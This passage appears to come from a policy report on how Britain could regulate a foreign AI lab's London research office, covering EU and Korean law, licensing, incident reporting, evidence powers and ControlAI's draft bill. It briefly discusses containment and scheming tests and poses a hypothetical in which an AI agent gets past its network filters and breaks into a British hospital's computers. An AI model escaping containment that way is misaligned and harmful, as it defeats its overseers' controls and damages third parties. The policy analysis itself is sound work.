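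*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who post models or code alongside their papers on platforms such as GitHub may fall under the EU AI Act. A lab that shares its work openly could therefore have duties that a more secretive lab avoids, although a free upload with no commercial activity behind it should not count as supply to the market.

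### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has a similar law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign AI company without an address or place of business in the country must appoint a local representative if in the previous year it had revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), at least 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of at least a million daily users in Korea.

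The representative submits the company's safety results to the science ministry, and the law treats a breach by the representative as a breach by the company. But the maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines after the law took effect. A lab that opens an office in Seoul no longer needs one, since officials can go to the office instead.

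Korea's safety duties cover fewer models than the EU's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that they apply only to models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU figure, and that also meet tests for being state of the art and for the severity of their risks. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but fall outside Korea's safety rules. Companies covered by the Korean rules must assess and manage risks, but the law creates no channel for reporting serious incidents.

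### How few countries regulate the seller of a model

Schwab and colleagues studied how common such duties are. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. They looked for rules in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They worked only from original texts, asked outside experts to check the results, and recorded an absence when they had completed the search of an area and found nothing.

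| What the study counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Laws, guidance documents, strategies and bills in scope | 101 |
| Provisions in the four areas | 382 |
| Provisions in binding law | 85 (22%) |
| Binding provisions in the EU | 26 |
| Binding provisions in Brazil | 18 |
| Binding provisions in the United Kingdom | 12 |
| Binding provisions in South Korea | 8 |
| Jurisdictions with no binding provision of their own | 10 |
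| Confirmed absences | 205 |

Very few binding rules apply to the companies that build models. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to a model's developer, one in the EU Act and one in the Korean Act. The paper's summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer, which does not fit its own account of the Korean provision. Only EU law requires a model's provider to report serious incidents.

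Britain has a lot of policy for model developers but little law. It has 44 provisions, more than any jurisdiction except the EU and Australia, but only 12 are binding. Those 12 are all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. AISI has no power to act on the results of its tests.

The study has some limits as a guide for host countries. It excludes defence and national security law, so it leaves out much of the law that Britain could use against a foreign lab. Its categories come partly from the EU Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete. It records what rules require rather than whether anyone obeys them. It also classes Britain as a country without a frontier developer because it goes by where developers have their headquarters. That is reasonable for comparing laws, but it groups Britain,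 where Google DeepMind has researchers in London, with countries where no frontier lab employs anyone.

Schwab and colleagues also describe a disagreement about whether a large market can change how labs build their models everywhere. One side argues that a lab can sell the same model worldwide and write extra documents for Europe, since paperwork is cheap compared with training. The other replies that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and keeping a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second argument is stronger for a measure such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model, which a lab has little reason to undo for other customers, than for testing and reporting, which a lab can limit to the models it sells in Europe.

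### The parent of the example branch as a seller

Suppose the American parent of the example branch sells access to its model in Germany. The London researchers designed part of the training method and ran some of the safety tests. The parent is the provider because it supplies the model to customers under its own name. The subsidiary sells nothing in the EU, so it has no duties of its own.

| Event | What EU law requires of the parent | What EU law requires of the London subsidiary |
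|---|---|---|
| London researchers invent a training method | Nothing | Nothing |
| The parent learns that a model it will sell in Germany will pass 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission | Nothing |
| London tests show that the model can help with cyberattacks | Take this into account in its risk assessment if it sells the model in the EU | Nothing |
| The parent starts selling the model in Germany | Meet all the duties for a model with systemic risk | Nothing |
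| The parent keeps its next model for staff in California and London | Normally nothing | Nothing |

EU law can still affect the London branch indirectly. The parent must describe in its technical documentation how it trained and tested the model, so it may need the branch's records, and the AI Office can ask the parent for more information. But the parent chooses when to sell the model, so officials may first learn of a dangerous result months after the researchers in London did.

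Moving the 300 researchers to Munich would not bring their experiments under the Act, because the exclusion for work before release applies in Germany too. The move would only make it easier for officials to question them about a product the Act already covers.

If Britain copied the EU Act, the parent would owe the same duties for any model it sold to British customers. Britain would have one advantage over the EU if Parliament gave its officials power to question staff, because they could compare the parent's safety documents with what the researchers in London knew. But the copied Act would have the same exclusions, so it wouldn't cover the branch's research until the parent released a model. The parent could also avoid the British duties by not selling a model in Britain. It could restrict its strongest model to American customers, as Anthropic had to do with Mythos 5 for a time, and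 300 people in London could still work on the model.

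## Safety duties on research carried out in the host country

Product rules don't cover most research done before release, so a law covering the example branch's work would need a different link to the host country. The obvious link is the researchers' presence in London, but their experiments run on American machines, so a court would have to decide whether those experiments take place in Britain.

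### Where a training run takes place

A researcher in London might start a training run at the parent company's data centre in Iowa. Software in Iowa would copy the training data from storage to thousands of chips. For several weeks, the researcher would monitor the model's progress from London and decide whether to continue the run, change a setting or stop.

Whether British law covers the run depends on which of these actions a statute regulates. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, for example, restricts copying in the United Kingdom, so American law normally governs a copy that a machine makes in Iowa, even if someone in London ordered it.

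Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in the High Court in 2023. It alleged that Stability, a London company, had copied its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. The claim depended on some of the work having happened in Britain, and in December 2023 a judge let it go to trial because documents or witnesses might still show that it had. By the trial in 2025, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned the claim (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). The court therefore never decided how much of a training run has to happen in Britain for British copyright law to apply.

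Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stable Diffusion itself was an illegal import. The High Court rejected it in November 2025 because the model's weights do not contain copies of the photographs, and the following month it gave Getty permission to appeal on that point. The appeal cannot revive the training claim. A win for Getty would apply to models that reach Britain, as Stable Diffusion did when British users downloaded it, but not to the example branch's models, because their weights stay in America.

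In the autumn of 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS whom Breese quotes, called this an overstatement. Developers can buy licences or use their own material, and those who do neither risk being sued by the copyright owners but are probably not committing a crime. The argument also has little to do with a foreign lab's London office, because copyright gives the lab a good reason to do its copying abroad, in Iowa for example, without giving it any reason to keep its researchers out of London.

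Other British laws cover what people in Britain do on computers abroad. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, someone in London who hacks a computer in Iowa commits a British offence, because the hacker is in Britain. Data protection law covers the use of personal data "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the UK, even if the servers are abroad. If the London researchers trained a model in Iowa on personal data, Britain's privacy regulator might already have authority over that work.

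Parliament could use either approach for AI safety. An act could cover training or testing a model in the context of a British establishment's activities, wherever the machines are. The act would have to say so clearly, because courts presume that acts apply only to conduct inside the country. Britain could then make rules for the run in Iowa, though it could not send anyone there to stop it.

### What the Commons committee found missing

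British law has few rules of this kind for AI developers. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) complained that the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems". Two months later another parliamentary committee published a more detailed list of what was missing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It names ten gaps:

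- definitions of harm and of acceptable risk
- legal powers to obtain access to models
- independent checks on companies' safety claims
- controls on training, containment and in-house use before release
- evidence of safety before release
- compulsory incident reports
- powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment
- safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights
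- liability and compensation for harm
- protection for whistleblowers

The committee makes recommendations on all ten. It also suggests that Britain may need five kinds of measure together: targeted legislation on known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It says the government should decide which risks are acceptable and answer to Parliament for the decision.

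The fourth gap matters most for a research office, because controls on training and in-house use would apply even to models the lab never sells. But the committee describes the American and Chinese companies behind most of the leading models as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". That is fair for a Chinese lab with no British staff, but too pessimistic for Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which have staff and property in London.

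A general duty to prevent harm would be harder to apply to a branch. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already requires employers to protect the public from the risks of their work, as far as is reasonably practicable, though Parliament wrote it with factories and building sites in mind. If a new act placed a similar duty on "developers", the example branch could argue that it developed only part of a model, and the parent that it developed nothing in Britain. The act would therefore need to cover anyone who contributes substantially to a model's development from the UK.

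### Orders and conditions

Parliament could write most research duties as orders to the American parent, such as an order to give AISI's testers access to a model. It could instead forbid anyone in Britain to work on the model until the parent had given that access.

The second way is to put a condition on local work. This suits a host country better, because British officials would have to pursue the parent abroad if it ignored a direct order, but could enforce a condition through the subsidiary. If the parent didn't meet the condition, its London researchers would have to stop work on the model, and British authorities could act against the subsidiary if the researchers continued. The condition would put more pressure on the parent the more it valued the London work.

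The penalty should fall on the companies, because it would be unfair to prosecute a junior engineer for a form that executives in California failed to send. Employees should have a defence if they reasonably relied on the company's statement that it had met the conditions.

The table applies eight possible duties to the example branch.

| Duty | Who would owe it | Could the branch comply alone? | How the parent could avoid it |
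|---|---|---|---|
| Register the research unit | Any company that employs or directs the researchers | Yes | Use contractors, or stay below the size threshold |
| Name a responsible officer | The subsidiary and the officer | Yes, on paper | Appoint someone with no influence |
| Report incidents | The subsidiary for what its staff know, the parent for the rest | Partly | Keep London staff off the lists that receive alerts |
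| Give testers access to models | The parent, which runs the servers | Only to what its own staff can open | Reduce London's access |
| File safety evidence | Both companies | Only for tests its staff ran | Divide the tests among several offices |
| Contain models used in-house | The parent for the servers, the subsidiary for how its staff use them | Partly | Run the riskiest experiments from California |
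| Protect whistleblowers | The subsidiary as employer, and the parent if it awards shares | Mostly | Tell London staff less |
| Obey a stop order | The subsidiary and its staff | Yes, for their own work | Have colleagues in California take over |

### Registration and a responsible officer

The government could use a register to see which research units exist, what they work on and which companies employ their staff. The employer matters at Google DeepMind because the researchers work for Alphabet companies other than the one with DeepMind's name. The duty to register should therefore apply to every company that employs or directs people in Britain who help design, train or test a frontier model.

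The threshold should count the computing used for a model anywhere in the world, because the example branch does none of its computing in Britain. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has "initiated the training" of one. A British act could borrow that phrase and apply it to companies whose staff start such a run from Britain. It would still not cover a small team that works only on training methods and never works with a large model, though that team's discovery might matter more than any single run.

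Officials can use a register to find which company to write to, and a responsible officer there has to reply. UK peers have already discussed whether executives should be personally liable for cyber security failures, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*.

Banking offers a more developed model. Since 2016, a foreign bank with a branch in Britain has had to put someone approved by the regulators in charge of the branch. The regulators can fine or ban that person for serious failings. Executives at a foreign parent may also need approval if they have significant influence over a British subsidiary bank. A comparable rule for AI could cover an executive in California who sets a London team's goals.

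Banks accept these rules because they cannot take deposits in Britain without permission. AI research requires no permission, so a lab with no licence to lose could appoint a lawyer who has no access to the training code and carry on as before. The act should at least let the officer halt the lab's work in London and protect him or her from dismissal for doing so.

### Incident reports and safety evidence

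After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Britain had no reporting rule specifically for frontier model developers. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was looking at how to identify and report near misses as well as accidents (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

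A duty to report near misses would suit a research office. If an agent in a London team's experiment tries to reach the internet and a filter blocks it, no one outside the lab is harmed or finds out. But the team will have the logs, and the subsidiary could report the attempt to AISI without asking its parent company in California. It could also report an attempt made during a run in Iowa if its own staff were monitoring the run.

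The subsidiary could not report what other teams had not shared with it. A law that punished it only for hiding what it knew would also give the parent a reason to leave the London office off incident alerts. Parliament could remove most of that incentive by requiring that anyone in Britain who works on a frontier model can see the full incident log for that model.

Safety evidence is meant to persuade officials that a step is safe enough before a lab takes it, whereas incident reports describe what has already gone wrong. The step might be a larger training run or letting staff use a new model for the first time. Britain has required this kind of evidence from operators of offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator writes a safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence, and the regulator has to accept it before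 the platform can operate.

The branch could file its own test results, but a full safety case would need results from the whole company. The parent may already have much of this material. California's act, as passed, requires large developers to send state officials regular summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their models in-house. Sending AISI the same summaries would take very little extra work, and a lab would find it hard to argue that a document it had already given to California officials was too sensitive to share with British ones.

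Summaries can leave out a lot. At a hearing on 30 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Filing with AISI in confidence would address a lab's worry about competitors, but the public would then have to trust AISI's judgement of what it read.

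Andy Burnham, the prime minister, set out four principles at the same hearing. Humans should keep control of AI at every level, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how well developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good ends. He suggested that the experts might work inside the labs. A London office is one of the few places where Britain could arrange that under its own law. An expert there could read test results as they came in and question the researchers directly. They would probably learn more that way than from a quarterly summary, though they would see only as much as the London staff did.

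### Access for testers

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists but cannot compel a lab to let it test anything. On 12 October, the day after the White House reversed its ban, Narayan told Parliament that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Parliament could give AISI a right to the same access that the lab's own researchers have in Britain. Testers might need only to send prompts, or they might need to use a version without the usual safeguards, retrain the model or read its weights. If a researcher in London could switch off the safeguards, an AISI tester could do so too. The subsidiary could comply by giving the tester a desk and an account, as it does for a new employee.

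The parent company could still close the tester's account from California, but under this rule its London staff would then have to stop using the model. A lab that depended on those staff would hesitate to do this, but one that did not might gradually reduce the London office's access until neither the researchers there nor AISI could see anything interesting.

The equal-access rule would not preserve AISI's access if the American government barred foreigners from a model, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. AISI and the London researchers would both lose access, and the parent would have broken no British law. But if the researchers had tested the model before the ban, AISI would have had the right to test it during the same weeks.

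### Containing models used in-house

Labs use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Before release, a model may have fewer safeguards than the public version and more access to the company's own code.

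Research inside labs has become riskier because labs now use models to build the next ones. A mistake during in-house use could carry over into later models before anyone outside the lab has seen the first. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham that there was evidence that using models this way was speeding up development. In a passage that he read to MPs, it warned that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it called this highly uncertain.

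Containment rules could require a lab to test a model for scheming (secretly working against its developers' intentions) before staff use it. They could also require the lab to limit which systems an agent can reach, record the agent's actions, and have a person approve risky ones. The branch could apply some of these rules by itself, because it decides which agents its staff start, which passwords they give those agents, and whether someone in London has to approve a change to the code. It doesn't control the network filters around the servers in Iowa, or the agents that other offices run on the same machines.

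Strict rules on AI agents in London alone would drive the research away, while the same agents kept running in America. Agents already write most of the leading labs' code, so London researchers who could not use the newest ones would soon fall behind colleagues in California, and the parent company would then give them less important work. Limits that most labs would accept everywhere, such as keeping records and requiring approval before an agent gets internet access, are less likely to have this effect.

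### Protecting researchers who report dangers

British whistleblowing law already covers much of what a London researcher might want to report. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that they are revealing a crime, a breach of a legal duty, or a danger to someone's health or safety, and that doing so is in the public interest. The Act applies whether the wrongdoing takes place in Britain or abroad, so a researcher in London who reports a dangerous run in Iowa can have the same protection as one who reports a safety hazard in the London office.

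A secrecy clause in an employment contract is void if it would prevent such a report. An employee dismissed for making one can claim uncapped compensation.

Whistleblower protection is weaker for AI safety than it appears. AI developers have few legal duties, so a researcher will seldom be able to report a breach of one. The researcher may also struggle to show that a model which might someday help a terrorist endangers anyone's health now. Each new research duty would therefore also extend protection to people who report breaches of it. Ministers could help by adding AISI to the official list of bodies that workers can report to, since the law protects reports to those bodies more readily than reports to a newspaper.

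The Act's protection is also weak for shares, because frontier labs pay researchers partly in shares of the parent company and the Act mainly covers how the employer treats researchers. If the parent cancelled a whistleblower's shares, the subsidiary, as the employer, could say it had done nothing. A new act could forbid retaliation by any company in the group and let the researcher recover the value of the shares from the subsidiary.

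On 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the business committee about the safety concerns that had led them to leave, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The law matters more to researchers who want to stay, because they still know what is happening at the lab.

This duty suits a host country best of the eight, because the people who know the information live there. The parent company in California cannot erase what they already know. It can only limit what they learn in future, which would make them worse at their jobs.

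### Stop orders

A stop order is the most dramatic of the eight duties and among the easiest to evade, because other people could continue the run in Iowa.

An order could even make the run more dangerous. If 60 of the 300 researchers were monitoring the model for signs of deception, sending them home would reduce supervision while the model kept the same number of chips. A sensible order would stop work that makes the model more capable but let the monitoring continue.

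Some of the powers under discussion in Britain to shut down AI systems or block suppliers are meant for problems other than research safety. Members of the House of Lords have called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, which Kelly (2026) describes as a kill switch in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. In August 2026 the government proposed changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order companies in critical sectors, such as energy, water, transport and health, to stop buying from a particular supplier or remove its equipment. According to Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, the power is based on the one Britain used against the Chinese company Huawei in British 5G networks, and the government could keep the supplier's name secret.

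Such an order would bind British customers, so it would work even if the supplier refused to cooperate. A hospital, for example, would have to stop using the model. But the example branch has no customers, and its researchers could keep developing the same model.

### How Britain licenses work on animal viruses

Parliament could require a licence for frontier research and attach the eight duties as conditions, instead of legislating for each one separately. Britain already licenses some dangerous research. Under the Specified Animal Pathogens Order 2008, nobody in England may keep the foot-and-mouth virus without a licence. The disease rarely affects people but spreads very quickly among livestock, and an outbreak in 2001 led to the slaughter of more than six million animals. Each licence covers particular premises and sets conditions for containment, such as treating waste water. Inspectors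 visit, and the government can suspend the licence.

In August 2007, when an earlier version of the order was in force, cattle in Surrey caught a laboratory strain of the virus. Two laboratories that used the strain shared a site a few miles away at Pirbright. One belonged to a publicly funded research institute and the other to Merial, a vaccine maker owned by Merck of the United States and Sanofi-Aventis of France. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through leaking drains, but could not establish which laboratory it came from.

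The government suspended Merial's licence to work with the live virus. Merial's foreign owners had no practical way around the suspension because the virus, tanks and drains were all at Pirbright in Surrey. Suspending an AI lab's licence, by contrast, would stop only its work in London.

AI researchers can work from home or while travelling, so a licence tied to one building would be easy to get round. The licence should cover the company's research anywhere in Britain, with the office serving mainly as a place to inspect. Inspectors there could check who connects to which model, what the AI agents did and whether anyone reviewed the records.

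Pirbright also shows the risk of letting a body with ties to a site license it. The agriculture department had licensed and inspected the site while also paying for work there. After the outbreak, an official review led by Sir Bill Callaghan recommended giving the inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, an independent regulator, and the government did so. AISI would have a similar conflict of interest, because it does joint research with Google DeepMind and depends on the goodwill of the labs whose licences it might have to suspend. A separate body could make the licensing decisions and use AISI's test results as evidence.

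### The government's plans

For a time Britain seemed likely to make testing compulsory. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek suitable legislation. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would turn the labs' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. Ministers then postponed the bill and never introduced it. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests, warning that Britain could lose access to foreign technology as a result (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

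The government never published a text showing how its proposed law would have treated work directed from London but carried out abroad. If the law had simply made the testing agreements binding, the location of the work would have mattered little, because the labs themselves had made the promises. The duty would have covered a model trained in Iowa even if no one in London had worked on it.

The government instead tabled an amendment to the cyber security bill on 19 October 2026, meant to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Further regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Much of what a lab would have to do therefore depends on rules the government has not yet written.

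The bill lets regulators designate "critical suppliers" to essential services and set security requirements for them. On Smith's reading, an AI developer could become one if an energy company or a data centre used its model, and could face sanctions if it refused to test its models.

This approach depends on who uses the model, not where the research is done. The parent of the example branch might have to report an incident involving a model that a British power company uses. It would probably have no such duty for a more capable model that its London staff were still developing, because no essential service depends on that model yet. Ministers could use the consultation to close this gap by asking designated suppliers to report serious incidents with their unreleased models too. That would be reasonable, since a lab that cannot contain its next model may also be careless with the current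 one. It is uncertain whether the bill's wording would allow this, and a lab that supplied no essential service would still not be covered.

### ControlAI's draft bill

The campaign group ControlAI has drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* that deals directly with research split between countries. It would make it a crime to develop superintelligence, defined as an AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security by overcoming or evading its armed forces, government, intelligence services or police.

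An offence requires activity in the United Kingdom, but only a "substantial part" of the activity's technical, computational, operational or organisational steps has to take place there. If the researchers designed, started and supervised the run in Iowa from London, a court could well find that a substantial part had taken place in Britain, even though every chip was in America. Unlike Getty, prosecutors would not have to show where the copying had happened.

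The draft also covers the parent company, because anyone who directs or materially influences activity in Britain counts as taking part in it. A court may consider who approved the money, assigned the staff and compute, or set the technical goals. An executive in California who did these things for the London team could therefore commit a British offence. Work done wholly outside Britain is exempt. Cases between these two leave a lot of room for argument, for instance if the London office wrote one of forty components in the training software.

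The draft's territorial test would be useful in a law with much milder prohibitions. The draft would ban intentional work towards automating AI research, meaning research in which AI systems shape the goals or methods without a person approving them at each important stage. Frontier labs probably do some of this already. A London team could break the law by letting agents choose and run experiments overnight.

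Safety researchers would also have reason to worry. The bill requires ministers to list dangerous skills, including hacking and manipulating people. If someone's work leads to a material improvement in one of these skills, the bill presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. A team that tested a defence by training a model to attack computers would then have to show that it had considered the risk properly.

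The penalties are far heavier than those for breaking a screening order. Individuals could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which for Alphabet would be about $40 billion. After a conviction, the court would have to order the relevant weights, code and hardware to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed. It could enforce that order on a laptop in London, but not on the weights stored in Iowa.

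Some of the draft's narrower powers would suit ordinary safety regulation much better:

- Inspectors could enter an office, demand explanations and use any AI system there. They could also test it without the lab watching and forbid the lab to keep their questions, so that it could not train the model to pass.
- Ministers could order a company to preserve records and equipment.
- Researchers could report offences anonymously, with immunity if they had acted in good faith and taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Retaliation against them would be a crime.
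- Companies that provide compute in Britain would keep a register of who uses it and for what purpose.

The last of these may not cover the example branch. The draft applies to anyone who makes compute available "in the United Kingdom", but it does not specify whether that includes chips in Iowa that people use from London. If those chips are excluded, the register would list a British university's modest cluster but omit the machines the branch uses every day.

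The draft would also let the home secretary issue an emergency direction, lasting up to six months and renewable, to a company whose model was approaching a dangerous level of skill, even if the company had broken no rule. On its face, the power is not limited to British companies or machines, so the home secretary could tell the American parent to halt the run in Iowa. But ignoring the direction would be an offence only if the activity took place in Britain. The parent could take its London researchers off the run, finish it with staff in California, and argue that the rest of the work had taken place wholly abroad.

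## Obtaining evidence and enforcing penalties when the parent is abroad

If an American parent claimed that its staff in California had finished a forbidden training run by themselves, British prosecutors would need records of who had worked on it and when, and the parent would hold most of them. Under any British safety law that covers a foreign lab, the company being investigated controls most of the evidence and keeps most of its money abroad.

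Suppose Parliament had required labs to report containment failures to a new regulator. In March, an AI agent at the parent's data centre in Iowa gets past its network filters and breaks into a British hospital's computers. Twelve researchers at the example branch see the alert. Executives in California decide not to report the break-in, but in June one of the researchers tells the regulator.

### Evidence in the London office

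The regulator could start with an information notice, which is a written demand for documents or answers by a fixed date, with a penalty for ignoring it. The subsidiary would have to reply because it is a British company. But a notice also warns the parent, so an unannounced inspection makes more sense if officials suspect that someone will delete records.

Inspectors would find laptops, notebooks and messages in the office, but an employee's open connection to the servers in Iowa might be more useful than all of them. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets officers who are lawfully searching a building demand electronic information that is "accessible from the premises" if they reasonably believe it is evidence that could otherwise be lost. It is unclear whether this power covers data on a foreign server, but an AI act could settle that. Since the parent could cut the connection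 at any moment, inspectors should copy the logs before questioning anyone.

If the laptops are encrypted, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 allows investigators with the right permission to demand the password. Refusing is punishable by up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case.

Interviews would probably produce the most evidence. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates major fraud and bribery in Britain, can compel people to answer its questions. Prosecutors normally cannot use the answers against the person who gave them, which makes it easier to be honest. With a similar power, the AI regulator could ask the twelve researchers when the alert arrived, who else received it and what the parent company in California told them to do. The researchers could also say which documents exist, so that the regulator could name them in its next demand.

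### KBR and documents held abroad

The leading case on a parent's documents involved KBR, Inc, an American engineering company whose British subsidiary the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) was investigating for suspected bribery. In April 2017 the SFO sent the subsidiary a notice under section 2(3) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987. The subsidiary handed over some documents but said that its parent held any others in the United States. In July, officers of KBR, Inc came to London for a meeting, where the SFO handed the company's executive vice president a second notice demanding material that the parent held abroad.

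In *R (on the application of KBR, Inc)* (2021), five UK Supreme Court justices unanimously held that the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) could not use section 2(3) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987 to make a foreign parent company hand over documents held abroad. KBR, Inc had no fixed place of business in Britain and had never carried on business there, but the High Court had upheld the SFO's notice because it thought the company had a "sufficient connection" with the country. The justices began with the presumption that British statutes do not apply abroad, and found no express words in section 2(3) to displace it. Parliament had also built a separate system for requesting evidence from other governments, with safeguards on how investigators use documents and when they return them. The justices thought it unlikely that Parliament had meant to let the SFO bypass those safeguards by threatening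 foreign companies with prosecution. They refused to read a "sufficient connection" test into the Act because that would have meant rewriting it.

The SFO's case collapsed after the ruling (Astraea Group, *SFO fraud case against KBR collapses following UK Supreme Court ruling*). But the justices accepted that the SFO could use section 2(3) to make a British company produce documents it holds overseas. The SFO's power therefore depends largely on which documents a subsidiary "holds". In civil cases, English courts have generally asked whether a company has a legal right to the documents or a standing arrangement to see them, and common ownership alone is not enough. The example branch's research contract with its parent might give it such a right. The parent could reply that London staff only have permission to look at its files, and that it can withdraw that permission.

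| Evidence of the March incident | Where it is | Could a power like section 2(3) reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the twelve researchers remember | London | Yes, by interview |
| Messages and notes on office laptops | London | Yes |
| The subsidiary's own test records | Iowa | Yes, through the subsidiary |
| The parent's incident log, which London staff can open | Iowa | Disputed |
| Emails between executives about whether to report | California | No, except for copies sent to London |

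Parliament could change the last two answers by legislating expressly. An AI act could let the regulator require any company that controls a frontier research unit in Britain to produce documents, wherever they are held. Competition law has already moved in this direction. In an investigation of BMW and Volkswagen, the Court of Appeal held that the competition regulator could demand documents from the German parents, because competition law treats companies that act as one economic unit as a single "undertaking". Parliament later added express wording on foreign companies.

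The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also lets ministers give orders to technology companies outside Britain. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) describes how a tribunal confirmed on 19 November 2026, against the government's wishes, that the home secretary had given Apple such an order about its encrypted iCloud service. Apple had stopped offering the service to new British users in February 2025. A company that receives a valid order may still withdraw a product rather than comply.

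If the parent refused a demand for its documents, Britain could ask the American government for help under a treaty on criminal evidence, a process that often takes months. A newer agreement, in force since 2022, lets British investigators send orders directly to American communications and cloud companies, but they may not use it to target American people or companies. The regulator might also apply to a federal court in California, which can order people in its district to give evidence for foreign proceedings. The court doesn't have to agree, and it might hesitate if the White House objected.

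### Holding the parent liable

A law that bases fines on worldwide turnover also has to specify which company owes the money, because the parent's turnover can set the amount without the parent being liable. Suppose the parent's sales are £30 billion a year and the fine is 5% of that, or £1.5 billion. If the subsidiary alone owed the money, it would become insolvent, and the parent might let that happen. The Online Safety Act 2023 avoids this by allowing Ofcom, the communications regulator, to make a parent company jointly liable for its subsidiary's breach.

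The parent can also be liable for its own conduct. If an executive in California told the London office to delete its copies of the alert, the executive could be guilty under the Serious Crime Act 2007 of encouraging a crime in England, despite being abroad at the time. Convicting the parent company is harder, because prosecutors have traditionally had to prove the guilt of someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind", although for economic crimes the guilt of a senior manager has been enough since 2023.

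The hospital could also sue for damages. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers to sue an English mining company in London over pollution from its Zambian subsidiary's mine. A parent may owe a duty of care to people outside the group if it takes over or supervises the activity that harms them. The Californian parent ran the agent itself, so the hospital would not have to prove that the parent had supervised anyone. The claim against the London subsidiary would be much weaker if its staff had only watched.

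Neither a criminal charge nor a negligence claim suits a case in which nobody meant harm and the important decisions were spread across several teams. British law addresses a similar difficulty with bribery. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors need not prove that any executive knew. The law firm Shearman & Sterling says the Act's perceived success led to further "failure to prevent" offences, starting with the facilitation of tax evasion in 2017. An offence of failing to prevent fraud, which applies to large organisations, followed in September 2025.

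The bribery offence covers foreign companies that carry on any part of their business in Britain. In 2020 Airbus, whose parent company is registered in the Netherlands, agreed to pay €991 million to settle British charges of failing to prevent bribery. But under official guidance on the Act, owning a British subsidiary does not by itself mean that a parent does business in Britain. An AI act would therefore need to expressly cover foreign companies that control a British research unit.

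It would also need a different trigger, because the existing offences require an underlying crime by a person, and an AI agent is not a person in law. Parliament could instead make it an offence for a company to let its agent gain unauthorised access to a computer in Britain, unless the company had reasonable safeguards. A jury would then have to decide what safeguards were reasonable for a model nobody had operated before, so the act should let the regulator publish standards that companies could follow and rely on in court.

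### Clearview AI's fines

A government may have the legal authority to fine a foreign company and still never collect the money. Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces and others a service that uses them to identify people. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice over its use of British residents' images.

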